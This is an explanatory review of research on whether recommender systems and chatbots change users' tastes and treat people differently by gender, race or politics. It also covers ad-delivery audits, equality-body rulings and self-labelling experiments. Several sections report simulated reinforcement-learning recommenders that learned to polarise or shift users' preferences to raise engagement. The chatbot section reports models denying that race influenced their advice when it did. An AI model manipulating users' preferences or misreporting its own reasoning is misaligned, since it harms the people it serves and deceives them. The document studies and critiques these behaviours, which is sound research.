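A system can also gain in the long run without changing anyone's tastes, by serving some users very well and letting others leave. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave after the first recommendation they dislike. One category of item pleases the first type 79% of the time and the second type 81%. Another category pleases one type 95% of the time and the other 10%. The first category is the better choice for the next click, but it averages 4.01 successful recommendations per user, compared with 9.55 for the second.

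### Why optimising the next click should be safe, and why it may not be

A system that optimises only for the next click is called myopic. It would show the woman a romance every time, because a 50% chance of a click is better than a 40% chance, and its training would not reward it for clicks that an action film might lead to later.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how reliable this protection is. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a system's performance, and hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. So a myopic recommender may have a hidden incentive to change its users, which a different training method could reveal.

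One test of this used a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −½. A program that considers only its current reward should still defect, and with ordinary training nearly all such programs did.

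Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that had cooperated earlier now scored higher as a result and were copied more often. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even when selection was based on a single round, because a program that cooperates in one round probably also cooperated in the round before. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also learned to cooperate in three of five runs without any such selection, although it too was set to ignore future rewards.

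Companies may do something similar by hand. If a service tests two versions of a recommender for several weeks and keeps the one with more engagement, it selects for delayed effects on users, even if both versions optimise only for the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training made the system's predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Typically, only one type of reader remained. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy passed 60%. Moving programs between environments, so that they couldn't benefit from their own earlier actions, had worked as a remedy in the game but did not work well in this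 simulation.

### Simulated systems that changed their users

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise reward over a sequence of actions, so the system has an incentive from the start to change what people want if that increases later reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) says a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected people's later preferences. This definition does not depend on intent.

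Their simulation had five users, from strong left to strong right, who each received 30 political articles. The strong-left user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of centrist or right-wing ones. Each article from the opposing side made a left- or right-wing user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. A Q-learning system learned to exploit this effect. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring the user's politics, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, and the rest showing mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist user, who was not affected in this way, mostly got centrist articles.

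The possible gain was modest. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks, while showing seven left-wing articles, then eight right-wing and fifteen left-wing ones, would get at most about 15. A simple rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source got about as many clicks as the trained system, though its random phase probably polarised users a little too. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising response into their simulated users, so their result shows that a system can find such a response if it exists.

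Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to detect such changes before a company launches a new recommender. They train a model on past recommendation lists and users' choices to infer how tastes evolve, then use it to simulate what would happen to them under the new system. Because deciding which changes are bad is hard, they compare the result with two "safe" alternatives. In one, people keep their original tastes. In the other, their tastes change as they would if the recommendations were random, which Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts.

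They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. The users gradually adopted tastes that the recommendations seemed likely to satisfy. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a system could get more engagement by moving them there. The table shows how well the items users chose matched their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have had with random recommendations.

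| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the myopic system by moving users into one region of the circle, where they chose items that had no value under their original preferences. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less far, so preferences can shift even when the system has no incentive to change them. Penalising the reinforcement learner for departing from the safe alternatives reduced its engagement by 30% but kept users much closer to both alternatives.

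The method also worked when the system trained on simulated users inferred from records, although these inferred users made harmful systems look better than they were. Judged by users' original tastes, the unpenalised reinforcement learner had an estimated score of 1.28 but a true score of −0.08. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the system would gain from changing what people want, and they say that this may not be true of real services. Their baseline, a stream of random items, is also debatable because random items influence taste too.

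### Being predictable and being stereotypical

On the invented service, a guess of "romance" for a typical woman's next film is right 70% of the time. For the woman who likes both genres equally, any guess is right half the time. For a woman who watches only action, "action" is always right, even though she is unlike the other women. A system that gained from predictability and knew each person's history well would push each of them toward watching only the genre they already prefer. The average gap between men and women would probably grow, but women who lean toward action would move away from their group.

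When the system knows little about a person, the tastes it can predict best are more likely to be stereotypical ones. If it has to guess from what similar people watched, people who resemble their group are easier to serve. The same is true if the model can't represent a mixed taste, as in the simulation by Guo and colleagues, where minority users received only one of the two topics they liked. Majority tastes may also have an advantage. Carroll and colleagues point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, and a system that exploited this would push people toward majority tastes. None of these studies used demographic groups, so it is unknown how often optimising for engagement would push people toward stereotypes.

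### What experiments on people have measured

If a service shows a woman more action films for a month and she keeps watching them afterwards, her taste may or may not have changed. Familiarity alone may have made her like them more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. She may be watching them out of habit, without liking them any better. Or she may have discovered films that she would always have enjoyed. Boredom would instead lead her to watch fewer of them, though it may wear off after a break. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask her what she likes, offer her action films and other genres equally, and check again later.

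Few experiments come close to testing whether recommendations change what people want. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2013 anchoring experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, in which people's ratings moved toward the predicted rating they had been shown. This is a change in how people express a preference, and it may not last. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, but this concerns belief rather than preference. The video experiment that Pappalardo and colleagues summarise found no detectable change in political attitudes.

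Larger experiments have measured what people choose. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as scripted shows or television series, and fewer from the rest. This design can show how visibility affects viewing, but a change in taste would be apparent only after the lists returned to normal.

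Even a lasting difference in behaviour might come from the system rather than from a change in taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social cause. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. According to the paper, this was mainly because the recommender had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and rearranged their feeds, rather than because of persuasion or novelty. An experiment on whether recommendations change taste would therefore have to keep the system from learning during the test, or delete what it had learned.

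A feed can also become more predictable to its operator without any change in what its users want. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of X, which found that the feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. The more accurately it tracks people's behaviour, the less its content matches what they care about.

Simulations of people have not supplied the missing evidence. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model agents received only action and horror recommendations, and after more than 20 pages they tended to rate those genres higher. But the agents may just be reproducing descriptions of people from their training text.

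Users may resist a recommender's influence by clicking less, according to two models from 2025. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, simulated users who kept clicking at a fixed rate drifted furthest from their original opinion, while those who clicked less and less returned to it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* finds that users who react this way can prevent long-run drift, but may end up not clicking at all. If real users behave this way, a system that pushes their opinions too far will lose engagement instead of gaining it.

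None of this work shows that a deployed system has learned to change people's tastes because doing so increases its reward. Large platforms do, however, use reinforcement learning that rewards long-run engagement. To test for tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, a company could train a second system on simulated users whose tastes never change and see whether its recommendations differ from the original's. The company would also have to ask real users what they want before and after receiving recommendations.

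## Do deployed advertising systems, feeds and chatbots treat people by gender, race or nationality?

Deployed systems do treat people differently, at least by gender and race. Researchers bought job adverts on Facebook and targeted all of them at both men and women, but the site showed some almost entirely to men and others mostly to women. Chatbots have recommended different neighbourhoods and universities depending on the race that users' messages hinted at. These experiments did not vary users' nationality, although researchers repeated some of them in several countries.

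Most of these tests used commercial systems, so they avoid the problems of an old film dataset. But outsiders can't see how such systems work and have to infer it from the output.

### Two reasons why an advert can miss women

When someone opens Facebook, the site holds an auction among the adverts whose chosen audience includes that person. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook also considers how likely people are to respond and how relevant the advert seems to this user. An advertising system is therefore a recommender system in which advertisers pay to have their adverts shown.

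An advert that is open to everybody can end up with an all-male audience, either because there is more competition to reach women or because the site predicts that women are less likely to click. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click, and the site values each showing at the bid times the predicted chance of a click (a simplification of Facebook's formula). If the predicted chance is 2% for everybody, each showing is worth 2 cents. The advert will then reach only men if rival adverts are worth 1.5 cents when shown to a man and 2.5 cents when shown to a woman. Now suppose rival adverts are worth 2 cents for everybody, but the site predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click. The advert is now worth 3 cents when shown to a man and 1 cent when shown to a woman, so it again reaches only men.

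*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) advertised education in science and technology on Facebook. Facebook showed the adverts to more men than women, although women were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker favoured the price explanation, suggesting that women's clicks made women more expensive to reach, so the adverts lost more of the auctions for women. This could happen even if Facebook's system had learned no stereotype about women and science.

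Ali and colleagues then tested both explanations, spending more than $8,500 on adverts. To isolate the effect of price, they aimed the same advert at the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached with the smallest budgets and under 45% with the largest, so price can change the share of men reached by at least ten percentage points.

Next, they kept the budget, target audience and timing the same and changed the content. The viewers of a bodybuilding advert were over 75% men on average, and those of a cosmetics advert were over 90% women. Both adverts competed with the same advertisers for the same people, so the price of reaching women can't explain the difference. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the adverts had no text or image, just a link to a bodybuilding or fashion website, their viewers were 48% and 40% male.

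Ali and colleagues tested whether the bodybuilding picture was reaching more men only because men had responded better to it. They swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, and the audiences' gender mix reversed within an hour, although men and women kept clicking at about the same rates as before. The team also used pictures that were 98% transparent, which looked like blank white squares to people but still contained the image data. When the adverts were targeted at all US adults, the transparent masculine pictures reached audiences that were about 60% men and the feminine ones about 45%, much the same as the visible versions. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the pictures and predicting who would respond before anybody had. It may have learned those predictions from responses to earlier adverts, but the experiment couldn't show this.

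### Adverts for jobs and homes

Ali and colleagues also advertised eleven kinds of job, linking to real vacancies. For each kind, they ran five adverts with different stock photographs, at the same time and targeted at the same audience. The people who saw the lumber adverts were 90% male and 72% white. Those who saw the supermarket cashier adverts were 85% women, those who saw the taxi adverts were 75% Black, and those who saw the janitor adverts were over 65% women and over 75% Black.

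Because Facebook doesn't report the race of an advert's audience, the researchers inferred it from location. They uploaded lists of about 900,000 white voters from one part of North Carolina and about 900,000 Black voters from another, then counted how many people each advert reached in each place. For the job adverts, this method mixes up race and region. If people around Charlotte were more interested in taxi work than people around Raleigh, the result would look like a racial difference.

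The housing test avoided this problem by running each advert twice, with the regions swapped. The audience ranged from 51% to over 72% Black, depending on the home advertised. A neutral advert that linked to Google also reached an audience about 72% Black, so some housing adverts reached audiences with a smaller share of Black users than the neutral advert did. The housing adverts showed little skew by gender.

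These percentages don't measure whether Facebook exaggerated group differences, in the sense used for films, because Ali and colleagues did not know how many men and women wanted each job. Facebook's predictions might have been accurate on average, but accuracy is a weaker defence here than it is for films. A woman who wants to work in forestry can't apply for a vacancy she never hears about, however few other women share her interest.

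Later tests found similar skews. In the UK, the campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts whose audiences were 96% male for mechanics, 95% female for nursery nurses, 75% male for pilots and 77% female for psychologists. A Brookings article on the lawsuit *Equal Rights Center v. Meta* describes a construction union whose adverts featured women but still went to an audience that was two-thirds male. It also cites a Carnegie Mellon study of neutrally targeted credit adverts, 58% of which reached a greater percentage of men than of women, even though women saw more adverts overall.

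### Decisions by the Dutch and French equality bodies

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's job adverts discriminated indirectly by gender, meaning that a practice that looked neutral put one group at a disadvantage. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes the main evidence, which came from adverts that Global Witness ran in several countries in 2022 and 2023. Men made up about 91% of the audience for adverts for jobs such as mechanic, and women about 79% for jobs such as preschool teacher.

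Meta, which owns Facebook, had to rebut the presumption of discrimination and failed. Its Irish subsidiary acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping, according to the Institute's finding, quoted in Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The Institute based its decision on Dutch equal treatment law, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. The decision isn't legally binding, but experts told Dotto that a court would have to consider it.

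Meta declined to comment. In 2023 it had said it did not allow advertisers to target these adverts by gender. But Global Witness was complaining about what Facebook does after an advertiser has chosen an audience, so a ban on targeting doesn't solve the problem.

The French Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. According to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, the watchdog recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and set a three-month deadline. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the ruling in early November.

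The two decisions carry legal weight, but they aren't two new measurements, because the complaints in both countries grew out of the Global Witness investigation. The decisions also concern Europe, while in the United States Meta settled a Justice Department case by agreeing to build a new system for delivering housing adverts, and has since changed how it delivers job and credit adverts. The 2019 figures may therefore no longer describe what Americans see.

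### A feed that favours people's own group

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends, so any group bias would appear in whose posts come first. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that a feed can learn a bias its users don't want. People scroll quickly, and snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than careful ones, so a system that treats every click as a preference will learn the prejudice too.

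They write the chance that someone engages with a post as

$$\Pr(\text{click})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u(1-b\,g)}},$$

where $u$ is how much the user really values the post, $g$ is 1 if it comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 if not, and $b$ is a bias that grows when people hurry. If $u=1$ and $b=0.3$, the user clicks on 73% of such posts from their own group and 67% of those from outside it.

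As written, however, the formula reverses the bias for posts that people usually skip. If $u=-1$, the chance of a click is 27% for the user's own group and 33% for others. Most posts in a feed get clicks well under half the time, so $u$ is negative and the formula would predict a bias in favour of other groups. Subtracting a fixed penalty from $u$ would express the idea better. The team's experiments don't depend on this formula.

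In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of 42. A stranger had supposedly recommended each film, and the researchers randomly assigned names that suggested the stranger's race and gender. Participants who had five minutes and a fast countdown were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if its recommender belonged to their own group. Among those who had fifteen minutes and no pressure, the preference was 1.4 points. But a second experiment with 753 white men found preferences of 0.5 points with the countdown and 0.8 without it, neither distinguishable from zero. So only one of the two experiments supports the claim that hurrying makes people's choices more biased.

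Agan and colleagues then trained ranking models on these choices. In both experiments, the model trained on hurried choices favoured the user's own group more, by 2.7 places against about 1 in the first and by 3.3 against 1.9 in the second. They conclude that a model can reveal and magnify a bias too small to detect in people's choices. This is possible because a model averages over many choices and then turns small differences into ranks. But it does the same with differences that arise by chance, and the second experiment can't rule out chance.

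For the Facebook audit, 662 American users shared their screens in video calls. Researchers recorded the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each person who posted, and users rated how much they wanted to see each post. At the same level of stated interest, posts from friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The team also compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users in India, where the gap was 1.11 places.

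Agan and colleagues call the gap of about one place in 60 sizable, because own-group posts in the quarter that users least wanted to see ranked nearly as high as other posts in the next quarter. This also suggests that the feed's order only weakly followed users' stated interest.

Agan and colleagues used friend suggestions as a comparison because people said they thought harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. Among 436 American users, the researchers found no detectable bias in the order of suggestions, and could rule out an advantage of more than about 0.2 places for the user's own group. This fits their theory, though the two systems differ in other ways. For friend suggestions, the researchers asked users how familiar each person was, not how much they wanted to add them. They also measured only the order of the list, so they would have missed any bias in who appeared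 on it.

The feed gave people somewhat less contact with friends from other groups than they said they wanted. This bias can separate groups without any assumption about their interests. It differs from stereotyping users' tastes, because the feed did not show Black users what Black people typically like.

### What test accounts can tell us

Researchers can open accounts that are identical except for a stated age or gender, instead of recruiting users. To find out whether a video app shows misogynistic content to teenage boys because they are boys, for example, they could register several 16-year-old boys and several 16-year-old girls, use the same kind of phone, and have every account watch each video for the same time. A consistent difference between the groups would then come from the stated gender. Several accounts of each kind are needed because two identical accounts can get different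 videos by chance.

A study that tests only boys' accounts can't show that an app treats boys differently, because girls' and adults' accounts might have received similar misogynistic videos. If the accounts linger on each of these videos, the study is also testing how the app responds to lingering, and an account may get more of them whatever gender it states.

Even a careful test can't show how often real boys see this material, because they skip videos, search for things, follow friends and lose interest. It can also underestimate the role of gender, because when all the test accounts watch the same things, an app can't infer gender from their viewing habits. And it can't show whether the videos change what anyone believes or chooses, because no real person is watching them.

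### Chatbots and hints about race

Users can reveal which group they belong to in the same message that asks a chatbot for a recommendation. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models with about 120,000 artificial requests for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests gave no clue to the user's race. Others used a dialect, mentioned something associated with a racial group, or stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black".

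The researchers looked up the racial make-up of every place a model recommended. Stating the user's race had a large effect on the recommendations, except for white users. Mentioning an association with a group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mostly serves Black communities, had a smaller but consistent effect, while dialect had little or none. The researchers took these associations from lists the models produced when asked what they linked with each group, so ordinary messages may contain weaker cues.

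Kantharuban and colleagues then asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations. The table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that models recommended to Black users.

| Model | No clue to race | Reply denied using race | Reply acknowledged using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 13.1% | 15.1% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.4% | 10.9% | 24.4% |
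| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 11.7% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The denials were often wrong, since the recommendations still differed from those for users who gave no clue. One exception was when Black users asked GPT-4o Mini about universities. The average Black share was 11.18% after a denial, almost the same as the 11.17% for users who gave no clue. The last two columns also differ in what users had disclosed, because models usually acknowledged race when a non-white user had stated it, but did so at most 7.7% of the time when the user had only hinted at it.

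When users gave no clue to their race, the models recommended places much like those they recommended to white users. A Black user who gave no clue therefore got recommendations meant for white users, which resembles assimilation to the majority, while one who mentioned their race got recommendations typical of their group. Those could be very narrow. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black population, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

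The models' descriptions also varied. Users who differed only in dialect mentioned the same transport needs, but the models tended to point out subways and buses to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and car access to Asian users.

### Identity inferred over a conversation

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, examined how such clues build up. They wrote 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. In some, every topic fitted a stereotype of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users. They ran the conversations through three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B), then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to see which group each model associated with the user.

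After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When the user asked directly what group they belonged to, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect questions sometimes produced answers that reflected the stereotyped group. For example, when a user who had stated no race asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

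Stating an identity helped only some of the time. When users gave their gender and then talked about interests associated with another gender, the probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of Llama conversations. Gemma's answers to indirect questions became 8 to 26 percentage points more likely to mention the stereotyped gender.

The probe results need some caution because a probe may be responding to the mention of miso soup in a conversation rather than to anything the model has stored about the user. Gemma's probe also gave increasingly random answers as neutral conversations went on. Changes in what the models wrote are better evidence, but they were less common.

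Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried adjusting the models' internal numbers. This worked well when they pushed the numbers toward the identity a user had stated. For users who had stated none, they pushed the numbers toward "no information", but this did not work, and the stereotyped group came up even more often in answers to indirect questions.

Neither of these studies tested a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Kantharuban and colleagues note that OpenAI had introduced such a feature, on by default. Memory could make stereotyping worse, because a hint from months ago could influence today's advice. But it also gives the system more evidence about the individual, which Rich expected to replace Grundy's first guesses. All the models in both studies are now several generations old, so the numbers may not apply to current chatbots.

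### Political camps in newer models

Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested newer models, but looked at political leanings instead of race or gender. They gave GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8 summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched on YouTube and asked them to reorder 30 suggestions to match that history. The histories came from American adults, and the main analysis covered right-leaning viewing. In YouTube's own order, a right-leaning video ranked above another 50% of the time, as expected by chance. The models raised this to between 59% and 71%, although their instructions did not mention politics.

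This isn't necessarily stereotyping, because the evidence was the person's own viewing. Stereotyping would mean assuming that someone who watches conservative videos about abortion also wants conservative videos about immigration. Ghasemian and colleagues came close to testing this with artificial viewing histories about a single topic. The models had to choose between videos on that topic from the opposite side and videos on other topics from the same side.

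For abortion and immigration, the models favoured videos on the same topic, even though this meant showing the opposite side's videos. For elections, they tended to favour videos from the same side, choosing them in up to 66% of comparisons. Election videos often discuss other issues, so the topic was less informative. The models therefore treated viewers as members of a political camp only in some cases.

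A simpler method that only compared the similarity of texts also favoured right-leaning videos for right-leaning viewers, by 69%, so this tendency isn't peculiar to chatbots. Adding instructions to broaden the range of views and demote extreme content lowered the models' figures by 13 to 24 percentage points. (What recommendations do to the range of politics people see is a larger question.)

### When people want their identity taken into account

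The same university recommendations can be good service when a student has stated her race but stereotyping when a chatbot has inferred it. A Black student who says she is Black when asking for recommendations may want to hear about historically Black universities. A chatbot that ignored this would give her worse advice than it gives a white student, whose needs the default already fits. If she mentions only her volunteering, she has not asked the chatbot to consider race, and any guess it makes from the volunteering may be wrong.

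Kantharuban and colleagues suggest that models use identity when the user wants it and make neutral assumptions otherwise. Their own results show how hard it is to be neutral, because the models' supposedly neutral answers resembled those for white users. Unlike an advertising auction, a chatbot can ask users what sort of campus or neighbourhood they would like, which could replace a guess based on race.

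A wrong guess about neighbourhoods also does more harm than one about films. Steering people toward neighbourhoods by race has a bad history in the United States, where redlining once denied minority residents housing and services outside certain areas.

### Skewed outputs and feedback loops

Agan and colleagues come closest to showing a feedback loop. In a third laboratory experiment, some participants chose films from a random order and others from the order produced by a model that had learned from hurried, biased choices. The model's order led participants to favour their own group more. To complete the loop, the researchers would have had to train another model on these later choices.

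In a snapshot of 104 Facebook users, friends of the user's own race accounted for 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that the feed showed, and 59.9% of the last ten that users had reacted to or commented on. If the feed learns from those reactions, it could further favour posts from friends of the user's own race. But data from a single point in time can't show whether the gap is growing.

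The advertising studies show only that the output is skewed. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, the skew began before people had responded to the adverts, so their responses can't have caused it. A slower feedback loop is plausible, because if few women see job adverts for mechanics, few women's clicks enter the data for the next advert. The Dutch case relied on similar reasoning about clicks, as MediaLaws explains, but nobody measured the skew over repeated rounds of training.

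The chatbot studies also show only that the output is skewed. Neplenbroek and colleagues wrote their users' messages from templates, so the models' answers could not influence what the users brought up next. Ghasemian and colleagues reordered each list once, and no users watched the videos.

Facebook could run the missing experiment by training one version of its feed on quick reactions and another on people's considered ratings, and assigning users to the two at random. It could then check whether the share of posts from users' own group diverged between the two versions over several rounds of retraining.

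## Do people come to see themselves as the recommendations describe them?

If people think an advertiser targeted them because of something they did, they can start to see themselves a little more as the advert portrays them, at least for a while. In the main experiments, the portrayal also had to fit how they already behaved. Students who thought an advertiser had picked them for their age and gender did not respond the same way. The evidence is therefore stronger that recommendations reinforce traits people already show than that they lead people to take on a stereotype of their group.

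In identity reinforcement, a user believes that a system has inferred something about them, accepts the inference, and acts on it. Take the woman on the invented film service who likes action and romance equally. If she notices that the service keeps offering her romances, she might decide that she must be a romance fan and choose more of them. Her choices would then seem to confirm the system's mistaken inference. Preference drift could produce the same viewing history, but she would come to enjoy romances more without seeing herself any differently.

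### Why a label might change someone

*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) starts from research on social labelling, which examines how people respond when others describe them. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers mention a classic study in which people who had given to charity were more likely to give again if they were afterwards called "charitable". The usual explanation is that people try to act consistently with who they believe they are, and that labels from others affect that belief.

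*Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) connects this to the looking-glass self, an older idea in sociology that we see ourselves as we think others see us. In one experiment it describes, people wrote about themselves to prepare for an interview. Their self-image shifted to match what they had written, but only if they expected the interview to take place. In another, people acted out a trait such as extraversion online, and feedback confirming the trait made them more likely to adopt it. Feedback from a computer also had some effect.

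These shifts may not last. Psychologists distinguish a fairly stable core self-concept from a working self-concept, which consists of whatever a situation brings to mind. According to Petro, studies of changing self-views typically measure the working kind. People also tend to keep their existing views of themselves, even unflattering ones, which should make them resist labels that don't fit.

Recommendations might also shape identity without people noticing that they have been labelled. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that if our past decisions are part of who we are, then the recommendations behind those decisions help make us who we are. This argument is philosophical and doesn't show how often this happens, but it means that a change in self-image after following recommendations need not come from labelling.

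### Four experiments with adverts

Behavioural targeting chooses adverts for people using what they have searched for, read or bought online. Summers and colleagues tested whether people treat such an advert as a label for themselves. In their first experiment, 188 college students spent ten minutes online, planning a trip and then browsing freely if they had time left. They all saw the same advert for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". Some read that the advertiser had targeted them based on their online activity, others read that it had used demographic information such as their gender and age, and the rest got no explanation.

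The students' average intention to buy a discount voucher for the restaurant was 4.18 among those who thought the advert reflected their behaviour, 3.56 among those given no explanation and 3.39 among those who thought it reflected their demographic group (Marsden, 2016, *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%*). The last two figures did not differ significantly. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) adds that students in the behavioural group were more likely to say the advert suggested they had sophisticated food preferences. This shows that they noticed the label, but not whether they believed it.

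Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* describes two of the later experiments, which asked people about themselves. In one, people shown an advert for a luxury watch rated themselves as more sophisticated if they thought the advertiser had used their browsing history than if they thought the advert wasn't targeted. In the other, people shown an advert for an environmentally friendly speaker saw themselves as "greener" if they believed it was targeted based on their behaviour, and were more willing to donate to an environmental charity. The donation had nothing to do with the speaker, so the advert had done more than make a product attractive.

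The fourth experiment tested whether a label had to fit people to affect how they saw themselves. Summers and colleagues advertised hot chocolate as a drink for either outdoors or indoors. The outdoor advert had no effect on people who weren't interested in outdoor activities. However, people who disliked the outdoors could come to feel even less outdoorsy after an advert that correctly targeted them on that basis. The labels therefore made some people feel more outdoorsy and others less, in each case strengthening an existing leaning.

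Marsden finds another explanation, priming, more convincing. Telling people that an advert reflects their online activity reminds them of that activity, and the reminder alone might make related traits come to mind more easily. This would also explain why mentioning age and gender had no effect, since neither reminds people of what they did online. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remind some people of their browsing without suggesting anybody had drawn conclusions from it.

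Each label was also one that most people would be happy to accept. The effect depends on people knowing about the targeting, and few did at the time. Advertisers marked behaviourally targeted adverts with a small blue triangle, and Oetting cites surveys in which between 6% and 37% of people recognised it. But the researchers told participants about the targeting in words. A modern feed titled "For You" makes the personalisation much more obvious than the triangle did.

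### From personal traits to group stereotypes

The result for demographic targeting is limited evidence about stereotypes, because "sophisticated" isn't a stereotype of young women or young men. The experiment suggests that people don't take a flattering label personally when they think everyone of their age and gender got the same advert. It doesn't show how a woman would react if a system told her that she personally had feminine tastes.

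It could also have missed a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

$$n\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each. With 188 students in three equal groups, or about 63 in each, $d$ would have to be about 0.5, which is a fairly large effect for a caption under an advert.

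Other evidence suggests that people respond badly when an advertiser openly addresses them as members of a group. UCLA Anderson Review describes a Facebook campaign by Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia that showed adverts for a new hard seltzer to more than 135,000 women. Half saw the line "We thought you should be the first to know". For the other half, the line began with "You're a woman", and this version got fewer clicks.

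But a woman is rarely told that she is seeing romances because she is a woman. The reason shown is more likely to be a film she watched, even if the list relies on what other women like, so a stereotype can look like a personal inference. Suppose the invented service gives romance-heavy lists to three women, who watch 70% romance, 50% romance and no romance at all. Going by the hot chocolate experiment, the woman who watches only action would ignore the implied label. The other two might accept it, because they already watch plenty of romances. Women on the service would then become more stereotypical on average, although none of them had taken on a trait she didn't already have. None of these advertising experiments tested this possibility.

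People may also accept descriptions that don't fit them. Petro cites interviews by Eslami and colleagues (2018) with people who had just seen the interests an advertising system had inferred for them. When an inference was wrong, many tried to explain it instead of calling it a mistake. They were satisfied with a wrong inference if it was something they would have been proud of.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, came closer to testing a real stereotype. They built two systems that suggested college majors based on people's interests, using data from Facebook. One learned only from users of the student's own gender. The other reduced the influence of gender by changing each user's vector $p_u$ to

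$$p_u'=p_u-(p_u\cdot v)\,v ,$$

where $v$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the average man's vector to the average woman's. The first system recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, while the second recommended computer science to men and women about equally often.

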